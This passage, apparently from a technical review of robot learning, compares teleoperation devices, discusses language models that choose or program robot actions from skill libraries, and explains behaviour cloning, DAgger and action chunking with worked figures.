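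### Headsets and inverse kinematics

A virtual-reality headset tracks the position and orientation of a controller in each of the operator's hands. The software typically records the starting positions and orientations of the controller and the robot's gripper, then applies the controller's movement to the gripper. If the operator's hand moves 10 centimetres forwards, the gripper should too. The software uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles needed to move the gripper there.

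The trouble is that the operator's hand can go where the robot's can't. The flat arm with two 40-centimetre links reaches at most 80 centimetres. With its elbow bent by $\theta_2$, the distance from shoulder to hand is $r=2L\cos(\theta_2/2)$, so moving the hand straight outwards at speed $\dot r$ requires an elbow speed of

$$|\dot\theta_2| = \frac{\dot r}{L\sin(\theta_2/2)}.$$

To move the hand straight outwards at 10 centimetres a second, the elbow must turn at 20 degrees a second when it is bent by 90 degrees. At a bend of 10 degrees, with the arm 3 millimetres short of its full reach, the elbow must turn at 164 degrees a second. At 2 degrees it must turn at about 820 degrees a second, which is faster than most arms can move.

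Joint limits cause a different failure. If the robot's elbow can bend by at most 150 degrees, its hand can't come closer than 21 centimetres to the shoulder, so the robot stops there while the operator's hand keeps moving. A limit can also rule out one of the two elbow positions that put the robot's hand in the same place. If the software switches to the other position, the whole arm may sweep through the scene even though the operator's hand has barely moved.

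Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *UniBiDex*, try to soften these failures on a robot with two seven-joint arms. At each step, their software looks for the small change in joint angles $\Delta q$ that minimises

$$\lVert J\Delta q-e\rVert^2+\omega\lVert\Delta q-\Delta q_{\text{leader}}\rVert^2+\mu^2\lVert\Delta q\rVert^2.$$

Here $e$ is the gripper movement the operator requested, and the matrix $J$ predicts the movement that $\Delta q$ would produce. The middle term applies to leader arms and pulls the robot's joints towards the leader arm's. A headset has no leader joints to match, so the software sets $\Delta q_{\text{leader}}$ to zero. The last term, called damping, penalises large joint movements.

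The flat arm shows what damping does. Let $s=L\sin(\theta_2/2)$ be the distance that the hand moves outwards per radian of elbow movement. If the middle term is left out and only the elbow counts, the elbow's speed changes from $\dot r/s$ to

$$\frac{s\,\dot r}{s^2+\mu^2}.$$

With $\mu$ at 0.05 metres, the hand loses only 3 per cent of its speed when the elbow is bent by 90 degrees. At 10 degrees, damping cuts the elbow's speed from 164 degrees a second to 54, which prevents a dangerous lurch, but it also cuts the hand's speed from 10 centimetres a second to 3.3, so the robot falls behind the operator.

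Li and colleagues also use the spare seventh joint to nudge both arms towards the nearest of ten stored poses that leave them room to move, without disturbing the grippers. An expert takes 5 to 10 minutes to record these poses for each task. In a kitchen-tidying test using the headset, the success rate was 60 per cent with the full system and 45 per cent with plain inverse kinematics.

The software checks only for abrupt joint movements. It doesn't check every part of both arms for collisions, because Li and colleagues found that such checks interfered with precise work near objects. The operator therefore has to notice if an elbow is about to hit the shelf, while mostly watching the grippers.

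### Leader arms and joint copying

A leader arm avoids inverse kinematics by copying each of its joint angles to the matching joint of the robot. The idea goes back to the remote arms of the 1940s and 1950s. It became popular again with ALOHA, a two-armed research robot that a team led by Stanford University released in 2023. The operator moves two small arms, and each one controls a larger arm with the same joint arrangement.

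ALOHA was cheap for a two-armed robot but still expensive for many laboratories. *U-ARM* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives its price as $24,000 in one place and over $50,000 in another. GELLO, a 3D-printed leader arm for an existing robot, cut the cost of the input device to about $270. Zou and colleagues reduced it to $50.50 for a six-joint version. A leader arm only has to measure angles, so they removed the gears from inexpensive servo motors and kept the sensors. They then adjusted the screws in the joints until the arm moved easily but didn't drop when the operator let go.

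Their software copies changes in angle:

$$\theta_{\text{robot}}=\theta_{\text{robot},0}+(\theta_{\text{leader}}-\theta_{\text{leader},0}).$$

If the leader's elbow starts at 12 degrees and the robot's at 90, turning the leader's to 20 moves the robot's to 98. The software ignores tiny changes, which may be sensor noise, and spreads larger ones over several steps. The two arms must have the same sequence of joints, but their proportions can differ because the operator can see the robot and correct its position. Zou and colleagues say that three joint layouts cover more than 95 per cent of commercial arms.

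As the robot's arm nears full stretch, the leader arm straightens too, so the operator can feel that little reach is left. But a small leader magnifies errors. *KUKAloha* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a leader about one seventh the size of the industrial arm it controls for construction work. If every link is scaled by this ratio, a slip of 1 centimetre at the handle moves the robot's gripper about 7 centimetres. The software therefore checks joint limits, speeds and possible collisions before the industrial arm moves.

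Leader arms with motors can also return forces to the operator, but a delay causes the stability problems described earlier. Li and colleagues estimate the contact force from the electric current in the robot's motors, after subtracting the part needed to hold up the arm. Their leader arm pushes back with this force, whereas their headset's controllers can only vibrate. U-ARM has no working motors, so its operator feels nothing when the robot touches something.

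### Handheld grippers that record without a robot

A person can also record a movement with no robot present. The Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI (2024), is a handheld gripper with a camera and a motion sensor. Software uses both to estimate the gripper's path, and it also records how far the gripper is open. As Ye and colleagues explain, it then stores each later pose relative to the current one. If $T_t$ is the gripper's pose at time $t$, the stored movement is

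$$T_{\text{rel}}=T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+k},$$

and the robot's target is its own current pose followed by $T_{\text{rel}}$. A recording might contain "8 centimetres forwards while turning 30 degrees", which a robot can carry out from wherever its gripper is. The position of the kitchen counter in the room where someone made the recording doesn't matter.

*Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a gripper to each hand, so that pinching the thumb and fingers together closes it. Each gripper weighs 386 grams, about half as much as the original UMI gripper. The person also wears a headset that tracks the head and both grippers, and the robot can later copy the head movements to look around. The complete recording kit costs less than $1,000.

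Recording with a handheld gripper postpones inverse kinematics until the robot tries the movement. A person can easily reach the back of a cupboard with the gripper even if the robot can't, and the failure appears only on replay, perhaps after hundreds of recordings. A teleoperator would see the problem at once. Some newer designs address this. RUMI uses augmented reality to show the person whether a robot could follow the movement. DexUMI, which is for multi-fingered robot hands, puts the person's hand in an exoskeleton that allows only movements the robot hand can make.

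### Why device rankings conflict

Xu and colleagues tested four ways to steer their construction arm past obstacles and pick up an object.

| Method | Success | Collisions | Time | Position error before grasping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 35% | 55% | 90 s | 33 cm |
| Teach pendant | 85% | 0% | 259 s | 4 cm |
| Leader arm | 60% | 10% | 78 s | 26 cm |
| Leader arm with automatic alignment | 80% | 5% | 44 s | 2 cm |

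With automatic alignment, the operator brings the gripper close enough for its camera to see a printed marker on the object. The software then disconnects the leader arm, and the robot aligns itself, grasps the object and returns to the pose where the software took over. Xu and colleagues call this shared control, but by the definitions used here it is brief autonomous execution. Automatic alignment accounts for much of their system's advantage, and it requires the marker and a stored grasp for that object.

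The teach pendant was slow but safe, so it suits a factory that needs only one good recording. At these speeds, 200 recordings would take about 14 hours with the pendant and just over 4 hours with the plain leader arm, not counting failed attempts.

Li and colleagues also found an advantage for leader arms. Four experienced operators unpacked a bag, filled a shelf, folded a towel and clamped it to a rack. With leader arms, the success rate was 75 per cent and successful runs took an average of 319 seconds, compared with 60 per cent and 672 seconds with a headset.

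The Pixel trial contradicts this ranking. Twelve people with varying experience used a two-armed wheeled robot to straighten pillows and pour beads from one wine glass into another.

| Device | Pillows | Pouring |
|---|---|---|
| Leader arms | 35.3 s | 36.9 s |
| VR controllers, with joysticks for driving | 39.0 s | 29.1 s |
| Worn grippers, no robot | 8.4 s | 6.7 s |

The leader arms were slightly faster for the pillows, and the VR controllers were faster for pouring. Participants most often ranked the VR controllers with joysticks as their first choice for steering the robot. Their least favorite was another VR mode, in which the robot's base copied their walking.

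The disagreement comes partly from the tasks. Straightening pillows involves driving, and operators of both devices in the table drove with joysticks. Neither task required much force, so force feedback through the leader arms could do little to help. Tao and colleagues expect leader arms to do better with stiff handles or tight insertions, but they haven't tested this.

The devices also differed between the two studies. Xu and colleagues attribute the headset's poor result to latency and unstable control. Pixel's operators wore the headset around their necks and watched the robot directly, so they had no video delay. Pixel's headset and leader arms both sent target poses to the same controller, which coordinated the robot's arms, body and wheels. The leader arms' joint angles only influenced the controller's choice of posture. The Pixel trial therefore compared two ways of giving targets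 to one controller and provides little evidence about joint copying.

None of these trials is large enough to settle the matter. Xu and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how many attempts they made. Their rates are all multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit 20 attempts per method. If so, the pendant beat automatic alignment by a single attempt. Li and colleagues list 40 attempts for each method, although four people making five attempts each would give 20. In the Pixel trial, teleoperation times on the two devices differed by 3.7 and 7.8 seconds, while the standard deviations ranged from 8.5 to 20.8 seconds.

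Every team also tested a device it had built. The tests may still be fair, but a team knows its own system best and chooses the task, the robot and the settings for the rival devices. Koh and colleagues' comparison with two gloves shows how much such choices matter. Eight people controlled a four-fingered robot hand to pick up a ball, put a nail in a hole and use a hammer. They did this once with the robot hand strapped to their own forearm and once with it mounted on a separate robot arm.

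| Device | Price | Success, robot hand on forearm | Success, separate robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-Mouse | under $150 | 86.7% | 52.5% |
| DOGlove | about $600 | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| Manus glove | about $7,000 | 62.5% | 36.7% |

The 86.7 per cent in Koh and colleagues' summary is for a robot hand mounted on the operator's forearm. The operator moves the hand with their own arm, which someone in another building can't do, so the relevant figure for teleoperation is 52.5 per cent, hardly better than DOGlove's. Using the separate arm, participants got the nail into the hole in 7 of 40 attempts with DEX-Mouse, 5 with DOGlove and 1 with the Manus glove.

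The prices also aren't directly comparable, because $150 covers only DEX-Mouse's parts while $7,000 is the Manus glove's retail price. Each finger of the robot hand had only two driven joints, so the hand couldn't reproduce much of the detail that an expensive glove measures. Still, the trial shows that a cheap device can be enough for a simple robot hand. DEX-Mouse may also have benefited from its force feedback, which the Manus glove lacked.

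The worn grippers' lead in the Pixel trial calls for similar caution. They were four to six times as fast as teleoperation because people did the tasks with their own hands. Tao and colleagues slow these recordings to half speed so that the robot can follow them reliably, so an 8.4-second recording takes about 17 seconds to play back, which is still quick. Every participant preferred the worn grippers. They are a good way to collect recordings, but an operator can't use them to control a robot in real time.

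### What the recordings leave out

When a glove, headset or leader arm drives a robot, the recording usually comes from the robot and contains its joint angles, commands and camera pictures, but often not forces. Suppose the operator commands the gripper to close to 4.8 centimetres, but a mug stops the fingers at 5.0. If the gripper behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the 2-millimetre difference produces a grip force of 2 newtons. Replaying the command would reproduce that grip, but replaying the measured opening of 5.0 centimetres would only bring the fingers into contact with the mug. ALOHA stores the leader's joint angles as the commands for this reason. However, if the next mug is 1 millimetre narrower, the same command produces half the force.

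Pixel's worn gripper has no force sensor either, but its pads are slightly softer than the robot's. When the person squeezes an object, the pads compress and the recorded opening is smaller. The robot then tries to close further and grips more firmly, which preserves some of the effect of the squeeze.

Touch sensors are still far from standard. Ye and colleagues' survey lists touch, force or torque signals for 16 of the 44 datasets recorded on real robots and 11 of the 21 recorded with handheld devices. Even gloves with touch sensors can give misleading readings, because soft sensors also respond when the hand bends and may miss a light contact.

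None of the 44 robot datasets lists the operator's gaze. A separate collection, GazeAct, contains data on where operators looked on the robot's camera display during 12,000 demonstrations. Without gaze data, a recording can show that an operator paused before pouring, but not whether they were checking the glass or the bottle. With Pixel's worn system, head movements roughly indicate where the person looked.

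Handheld recordings also lack the robot's joint angles and motor currents, because no robot was used. Recordings made with automatic help contain movements that the person never made. In KUKAloha, the software performs the last part of every grasp, so its recordings don't show how a person would line up the gripper. Ye and colleagues recommend reporting how much assistance operators had.

Software can sometimes infer a missing signal, but only if it left a trace in other recorded data. The soft fingers of Pixel's robot, for instance, visibly deform in the wrist cameras' pictures, which gives some indication of the grip. But if a person holds a door open with an elbow while carrying a cup through, Pixel's worn system records the paths of the head and both grippers, not the elbow's contact with the door. A robot that followed those paths would carry the cup into the closing door.

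## Language models that choose actions from a library, since 2022

The astronauts who worked with Rollin' Justin chose every action from a menu. Since 2022, roboticists have been using language models to make that choice. These are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A person types or says "put the mug away", and the model picks one stored action after another until it determines that the task is complete.

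### What is useful and what is possible

A language model trained only on text has no information about the particular robot it is used with. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with a system called SayCan. The robot has a list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The model only calculates how likely each description is to be the next step in answering the request, rather than writing its own plan.

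A second number estimates whether the robot can complete that skill from where it is now. It comes from a value function, a neural network that looks at the camera picture and the skill's description. In training, a successful run earned 1 and any other run earned 0, so the output approximates a probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{right next step}\mid\text{request, steps so far})\times P(\text{skill succeeds}\mid\text{current scene}).$$

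Suppose the sponge is out of sight and an apple lies in front of the gripper. With invented figures, the scores might be:

| Skill | Right next step | Succeeds now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The robot goes to find a sponge. The software adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. Once the sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might have the highest score, $0.60\times0.80=0.48$. The process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

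Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails brings the task no closer to completion. However, the rule treats all failures as equally bad, even though a failed attempt to lift a full glass is worse than a failed search for a sponge.

Ahn and colleagues gave a wheeled, one-armed robot 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that needed ten or more skills. Human raters judged separately whether each plan was right and whether the robot carried it out. In the mock office kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, 84 per cent of the plans were right and 74 per cent of the instructions succeeded. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. If no wrong plan succeeded by accident, the robot completed 88 per cent of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74 per cent in the real one. Moving to the real kitchen made the skills less reliable but hardly affected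 how well the robot chose them.

Without the value function, 67 per cent of the plans were correct. The value function helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, such as "put the coke on the counter" when the robot might already be holding the can. It raised the share of correct plans for these instructions from 18 to 64 per cent.

The language model caused about two thirds of the errors. On long tasks it often stopped too early, for example after bringing only one of two objects. It also did poorly on requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple", but did better when it first wrote a line explaining what the user wanted.

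New skills were easy to add to the list. To let the robot use drawers, the researchers supplied the skills, their value functions and an example for the model to follow. The model then planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because the drawer movements kept failing.

### Programs instead of single choices

A list of skills can't express "put the mug 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl" unless someone has stored a skill for that distance. In *Code as Policies* (2023), Liang and colleagues had a language model write a short Python program instead. The program calls library functions for seeing and moving, and does the arithmetic in between. For the mug, it might look like this:

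```python
mug = locate("mug")
bowl = locate("bowl")
pick_up(mug)
if gripper_width() > 0:
    place(bowl.x + 0.10, bowl.y)
```

If the gripper has closed on nothing, its width is zero and the robot skips the last step. A program can also use loops to keep correcting a movement without querying the model again.

*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of such systems by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that the programs succeeded 80 per cent of the time on long tasks with unfamiliar instructions, compared with 64 per cent for a planner that wrote its steps in words. The programs could still use only the library's movements and the objects its vision functions could describe.

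*ChatGPT for Robotics*, which a Microsoft team released in 2023, applied the idea to a general chat model. It set out principles for describing a function library in the model's instructions, and its examples included drones. Delays matter more for a drone than for an arm, because an arm can hold still while the model writes the next few lines, but a drone has to keep flying. TypeFly, a later drone system, used a compact programming language to cut response times by up to 62 per cent.

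Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, compared writing programs with calling functions one at a time, keeping everything else the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model that takes images as well as text, controlled simulated robots through the same set of functions both ways. When it called functions one at a time, it got three camera pictures back after every movement. Its short programs could check results, retry, and return only the pictures it asked for. Across 700 task instances, programs raised the success rate from 63.1 to 71.7 per cent. On tasks that both versions solved, programs cut the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74. Each attempt had a fixed limit on model calls, which probably accounts for some of the gain in success, since a program gets more done per call.

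In a test called URAI, described in the survey by Li and colleagues, programs written entirely in advance succeeded 24 per cent of the time, while models that chose again after each result succeeded 56 per cent of the time. The success rate of another system, VLCP, rose from 3.5 to 35.1 per cent when its model could rewrite the program during the task. Both versions of VLCP received sensor readings throughout, so the improvement came from being able to change the program's logic. Writing short programs and checking the scene again between them seems to combine the advantages of planning ahead and choosing step by step.

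A model can only call functions that it has been told about. *ROS-LLM* (Mower, Wan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a library in which each action has a name, a type and a description of what it does and what information it takes and returns. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used open-source software that connects a robot's sensors, motors and programs. ROS-LLM puts the action descriptions into the model's instructions, along with the user's request and sensor readings turned into sentences such as "the gripper is open".

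The language model can output a plain sequence of actions, a state machine (a set of states with rules for moving between them) or a behaviour tree, whose branches determine what the robot tries next when a step succeeds or fails. Each action reports whether it failed. A grasp counts as failed if the gripper closes fully and as successful otherwise, even if the gripper is holding the wrong mug. After each run, the user can type a correction. People without programming skills can add actions by teleoperating the robot or guiding its arm by hand.

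### Teaching a robot to open an oven

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the LLM-Based Robot Manipulation Through Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this combination of language, teleoperation and recording in a kitchen. Their robot, Toyota's Human Support Robot, has one arm on a wheeled base. GPT-4 broke each request into smaller tasks and chose functions for them from a basic library. Separate functions moved the gripper to a named object, opened or closed the gripper, drove the base in an arc to swing a door open, and pushed a door shut. A vision program found the objects and gave the model their names and numbers. If there were three cups, it labelled them from left to right, so "the middle cup" became "cup2".

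The library's functions for doors worked for a microwave, whose door swings sideways on a vertical hinge. When asked to open an oven door hinged at the bottom, GPT-4 chose the same functions because the library had nothing better, and the robot would have pulled the door sideways.

At this point the user stopped the robot and took over. A headset showed the view from the robot's head, which turned with the user's own, and a controller in the user's hand steered the robot's hand. The system recorded the demonstration and stored it as movement primitives. In the user interface, the recorded movements then replaced the functions that didn't work:

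| Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|
| Move to the oven handle | Replay "open_oven_handle" |
| Close the gripper | (deleted) |
| Drive the base in an arc | Replay "open_oven_handle_ex" |

GPT-4 named the corrected sequence "open_oven_handle", joining the action to its target. When the user next asked for the oven to be opened, the model produced the same name and the software fetched the sequence. The user also taught the robot to close the oven and to open a cabinet whose door has to be pushed in before it can be pulled, both in the same way.

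Liu and colleagues then ran each of seven tasks 23 times. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Task | Uses taught movements | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put or stack an object | no | 21 | 91.3% |
| Open the microwave | no | 19 | 82.6% |
| Open the oven | yes | 21 | 91.3% |
| Open the cabinet | yes | 20 | 87.0% |
| Clean the table | no | 20 | 87.0% |
| Warm up an apple | no | 14 | 60.9% |
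| Roast an apple | yes | 13 | 56.5% |
| All 161 trials | | 128 | 79.5% |

The robot opened the oven by a taught movement at least as reliably as it opened the microwave by a programmed one. Liu and colleagues tried the oven and the cabinet only once each with the basic library, which is too few attempts to establish a failure rate. Both attempts failed because no function in the library could pull a door downwards or push it before pulling. Teaching supplied the missing movements, but the results don't show whether it works better than having an engineer program them.

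The user also had to notice the problem and know how the door opened. GPT-4's program was valid but wrong for this oven, and the software would have run it.

### How errors multiply

Warming up the apple takes four steps: open the microwave, put the apple in, close the door and switch it on. If step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability

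$$P=p_1p_2p_3p_4.$$

Leaving out the two apple tasks, the robot succeeded in 101 of 115 trials, or 88 per cent. Four steps at that rate give

$$0.88^4\approx0.60,$$

close to the measured 60.9 per cent.

The match is this close partly by luck, because with only 23 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 40 and 80 per cent. If each placement succeeds 91.3 per cent of the time, cleaning a table with three objects should succeed 76 per cent of the time, but the robot managed 87 per cent. The steps also weren't fully independent, because they all relied on the same vision program, whose estimates of an object's position were typically off by about 1 centimetre. The apple was 6.3 centimetres high and the oven's opening was 8.6, which left 1.15 centimetres above and below, so an ordinary vision error could use up the whole margin.

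The chance of completing a task falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeds 88 per cent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 28 per cent of the time. To complete ten steps nine times out of ten, the robot needs to succeed at each step about 99 per cent of the time. An action that looks dependable in a demonstration may therefore be too unreliable for a library of actions meant to be combined.

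Retrying helps if the robot can tell that a step has failed and the failure has done no damage. With one retry, a step that succeeds 88 per cent of the time rises to

$$1-0.12^2=0.986,$$

and four such steps succeed 94 per cent of the time. But the software has to detect the failure first. On FailBench, a test of thirteen programs that judge robot actions from pictures, the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, according to Li and colleagues in their survey. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, one for recognising successes and one for recognising failures. If the checker catches 77 per cent of the failures, each step succeeds with probability

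$$0.88+0.12\times0.77\times0.88=0.961,$$

and the four-step task succeeds 85 per cent of the time. Even that is optimistic, because a checker with this accuracy also raises false alarms. A robot that repeats "put the apple in" after it has already done so may knock the apple out of place.

Liu and colleagues judged that 157 of the 161 plans in their experiment would have worked if the robot had seen and moved perfectly. Four of the 33 failures therefore came from faulty plans, and the other 29 came from locating objects or moving. As with SayCan's drawers, a better language model would have prevented few of the failures.

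### When the model calls the wrong name

Three of the four unworkable plans were for roasting the apple. Liu and colleagues blame wrong calls to the stored movements, such as GPT-4 calling "close_oven_handle" instead of "close_oven".

"close_oven_handle" was an understandable mistake, because the movement for opening the oven was called "open_oven_handle". The model generated the name again each time instead of choosing it from a list, and a computer treats two different names as separate entries even if they mean the same thing to a person. Liu and colleagues note that long tasks are especially prone to this error because the model has more chances to swap one word for another.

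Software can catch a nonexistent action name by checking it against the library before the robot moves. SayCan avoids the problem because its model can only score descriptions already on the list. Neither method prevents the model from picking the wrong existing action. In the oven sequence, "open_oven_handle" reaches for the handle and "open_oven_handle_ex" pulls it. Both names are valid, so checking them wouldn't stop the robot from pulling before it had reached the handle. A precondition such as "the hand is at the handle" could prevent this.

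Changing an action in a library can break other tasks that use it. If a user teaches the robot a better way to close the oven, the new movement might leave the arm in front of the knob that the next step has to turn. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a system, RPG, that accepts a revised action only after it has passed a set of practice tasks. Software engineers similarly rerun old tests after changing a program, but a robot's tests take up robot time, and someone may have to reset the kitchen after each one.

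### A humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-6 Astra to control a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Many humanoids have three layers of software. A large model interprets the request, a vision-language-action model turns its decisions into movement commands, and a fast controller keeps the robot balanced while it carries them out. HomeBody removes the middle layer and has GPT-6 Astra directly call skills for walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it.

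The robot first explores the room, with the model choosing where to look. The model then uses the pictures and laser measurements to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in a simulator, which gives it a record of objects no longer in view. Each skill takes a target and reports its result, so the model can change its next choice if something goes wrong. The skills can also make some corrections and retries themselves.

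Huh and colleagues demonstrated the robot in a kitchen where they had not trained it. In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to gather the coffee bags in the middle of the kitchen island and throw away the spoiled milk and juice cartons. In another, the person said they had forgotten their medicine, which was out of sight in a drawer. The robot used its stored pictures to find the drawer, opened it with its right hand, gave the medicine to the person, and threw away a carton with its left hand.

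The evidence on the project's page is video demonstrations, with no success rates. The videos show that the robot can do these tasks, but not how often it fails or how much help it then needs. The clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer plays at up to 14 times normal speed, so the skill is also slow.

Counts from other robots suggest why the success rate matters. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes the same model controlling real robots, partly by steering them directly and partly through simpler commands. A two-armed robot succeeded in all nine reported runs of six tabletop tasks, including wiping up a spill, but unreported runs may include failures. An arm on a small wheeled base, which could drive to three fixed points, succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts to find things in a room.

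In larger comparisons in simulation, models were also better at planning than at controlling movement. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3 per cent of the planning tasks, in which it arranged ready-made operations, and 41.8 per cent of the tasks that required control of a robot's arm or gripper. The two sets contained different tasks, so execution doesn't explain the whole gap. Some models also stopped before completing the task, as SayCan's had four years earlier. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots directly and succeeded at 73 per cent of tasks that tested its understanding of the instruction and 33 per cent of long tasks.

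### Whether strong models still need a library

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra controls a robot better by choosing named actions from a library or by giving positions for the gripper directly. Each method had 111 attempts across 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit on many tasks. Giving positions directly scored 38.0, named operations such as "pick" and "handover" scored 34.6, and a library that another model wrote and revised over five rounds of practice scored 37.0.

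These differences are small enough to be chance, but the named operations clearly didn't help. They changed the model's behavior more than its performance. In the 42 attempts that Wang and colleagues reviewed on video, the robot with these operations moved its wrist cameras for a better view 211 times instead of 59, and dropped 35 objects instead of 26. The operations only combined the same position commands, so they gave the robot no new abilities. Giving the model estimates of depth, letting it calculate positions with code and removing the limit on its decisions had a much larger effect, raising the score to 50.3.

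The benefit of a library also depends on the model that uses it. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a test with 250 stored skills and 100 altered versions of standard tasks. Skills selected for each task raised a weak model's success rate from 11 to 63 per cent. In a separate run, the strongest model's success rate fell from 92 to 61 per cent when it could use only stored skills. A library gives a weak model movements that it couldn't generate, but restricting a strong model to stored skills can prevent it from using a better movement.

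HomeBody's skills keep a walking robot upright, which the model currently can't do. World Action Agent, another system in the survey, needed an average of 31 model calls and 150 seconds per task, or one call about every 5 seconds. That is fast enough to choose the next object, but a humanoid that waited 5 seconds to correct its balance would fall. Stored skills are therefore likely to remain useful for fast movements, even if models take over the slower ones.

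A model can also write the library actions in advance and take no part in running them. In ACE-CaP-0, also described in the survey, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and tested programs on two real arms. A person could help to reset the scene up to ten times per task. The finished programs then ran without a person or a model and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92 per cent) across eight tasks. This is among the strongest results on real arms, but the success rate doesn't reflect the work of developing the programs. In a similar project on two real arms, the first success took about an hour and a half for the easiest task and 45 hours for a harder one.

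The timing of a person's teaching may affect how well the finished program works. In one ACE-CaP-0 experiment, the robot had to insert a charger. The program succeeded in 26 of 30 trials when the model could ask for a demonstration during development, and in 16 when it received the same guidance at the start. Each figure comes from a single development run, so another run might differ. In Liu and colleagues' kitchen, too, the user taught the oven movement only after seeing which part of the program was wrong.

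## Policies learned from demonstrations and corrections

Each movement in an action library comes from an engineer's program or from one or a few recordings, while a policy is trained on hundreds or thousands of recordings. The policy computes each new movement from the current camera images and joint angles instead of replaying a recording.

### From replay to behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a policy. Software cuts every demonstration into pairs, each made up of an observation $o$ (the pictures and joint angles at one moment) and the action $a$ that the person commanded at that moment. Fifty one-minute demonstrations at 30 steps a second give 90,000 pairs. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to bring its output as close as possible to the person's actions, for instance by minimising

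$$\sum_{(o,a)}\lVert \pi_\theta(o)-a\rVert^2 .$$

A factory arm that replays recorded joint angles misses a door handle that has moved by 5 centimetres. A network trained on demonstrations with the handle in fifty slightly different places learns how the arm's movement depends on where the handle appears in the camera image, and it can usually reach the handle in a new place within the range they cover. Unlike a movement primitive, the network doesn't need a separate system to supply the goal.

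However, the pairs cover only situations the demonstrators got into. A skilled person rarely lets the gripper drift 2 centimetres to the left of the handle, so few pairs show how to get back from there. If a small error takes the policy there, its next movement is little better than a guess, and the next error is likely to be larger. In a post about its robot model $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$, the US company Physical Intelligence (2025) says these compounding errors are why it is easy to get robots trained only on demonstrations to succeed half the time, but very hard to get them to succeed every time.

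### How fast the errors grow

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as the scene still looks like the demonstrations. In the worst case it never recovers from the first mistake, so every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ steps, and the expected number of wrong steps in a run is roughly

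$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon T^2 .$$

The length appears squared because a longer task offers more chances to make the first mistake and also leaves more steps to lose after it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general upper bound of the same form. If $J$ is the expected number of wrong steps in a run, then

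$$J(\text{policy})\le J(\text{demonstrator})+T^2\varepsilon .$$

A task of 1,000 steps lasts about 33 seconds at 30 steps a second. With an error rate of 0.0001, the policy makes a mistake in only about one run in ten, but the sum gives an average of about 50 wrong steps per run, and the bound allows for 100.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains the policy on the situations it gets itself into. The policy controls the robot, and an expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train the policy again and repeat the cycle. After enough rounds, the bound is approximately

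$$J(\text{policy})\le J(\text{demonstrator})+uT\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the most that a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight after it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, the bounds on the extra wrong steps per run are:

| Method | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | 400 |
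| DAgger, if a mistake costs 1 step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DAgger, if a mistake costs 20 steps | 2 | 4 |

Using the same error rate for both methods favors DAgger, because its policy has to be right in a wider range of situations. The bound also depends on mistakes being easy to correct. If the robot drops a glass, even an expert can't complete the task, so $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound again grows with the square of the task length.

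### Chunks and noise

In 2023, researchers introduced two techniques that made cloned policies more practical. One of them, action chunking, came with the ALOHA robot described earlier and makes the network output a short sequence of movements at once. With 30 movements in each chunk, a task of 1,000 steps needs about 33 decisions. If the network still gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, the behaviour-cloning bound falls from 100 wrong steps to about 3. But if a chunk is 30 times as likely to be wrong as a single movement, the bound returns to 100. A robot that completes a one-second chunk before using new camera images may also take most of a second to respond to a slipping mug.

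Diffusion policies can learn from demonstrators who do the same task in different ways. If half of them go around a glass on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises the squared error learns the average route and hits the glass, as a blend of recorded movements would. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into one of the demonstrated routes.

Many current robot models use a close relative called flow matching. In training, the software mixes a recorded action $A$ with random noise $n$,

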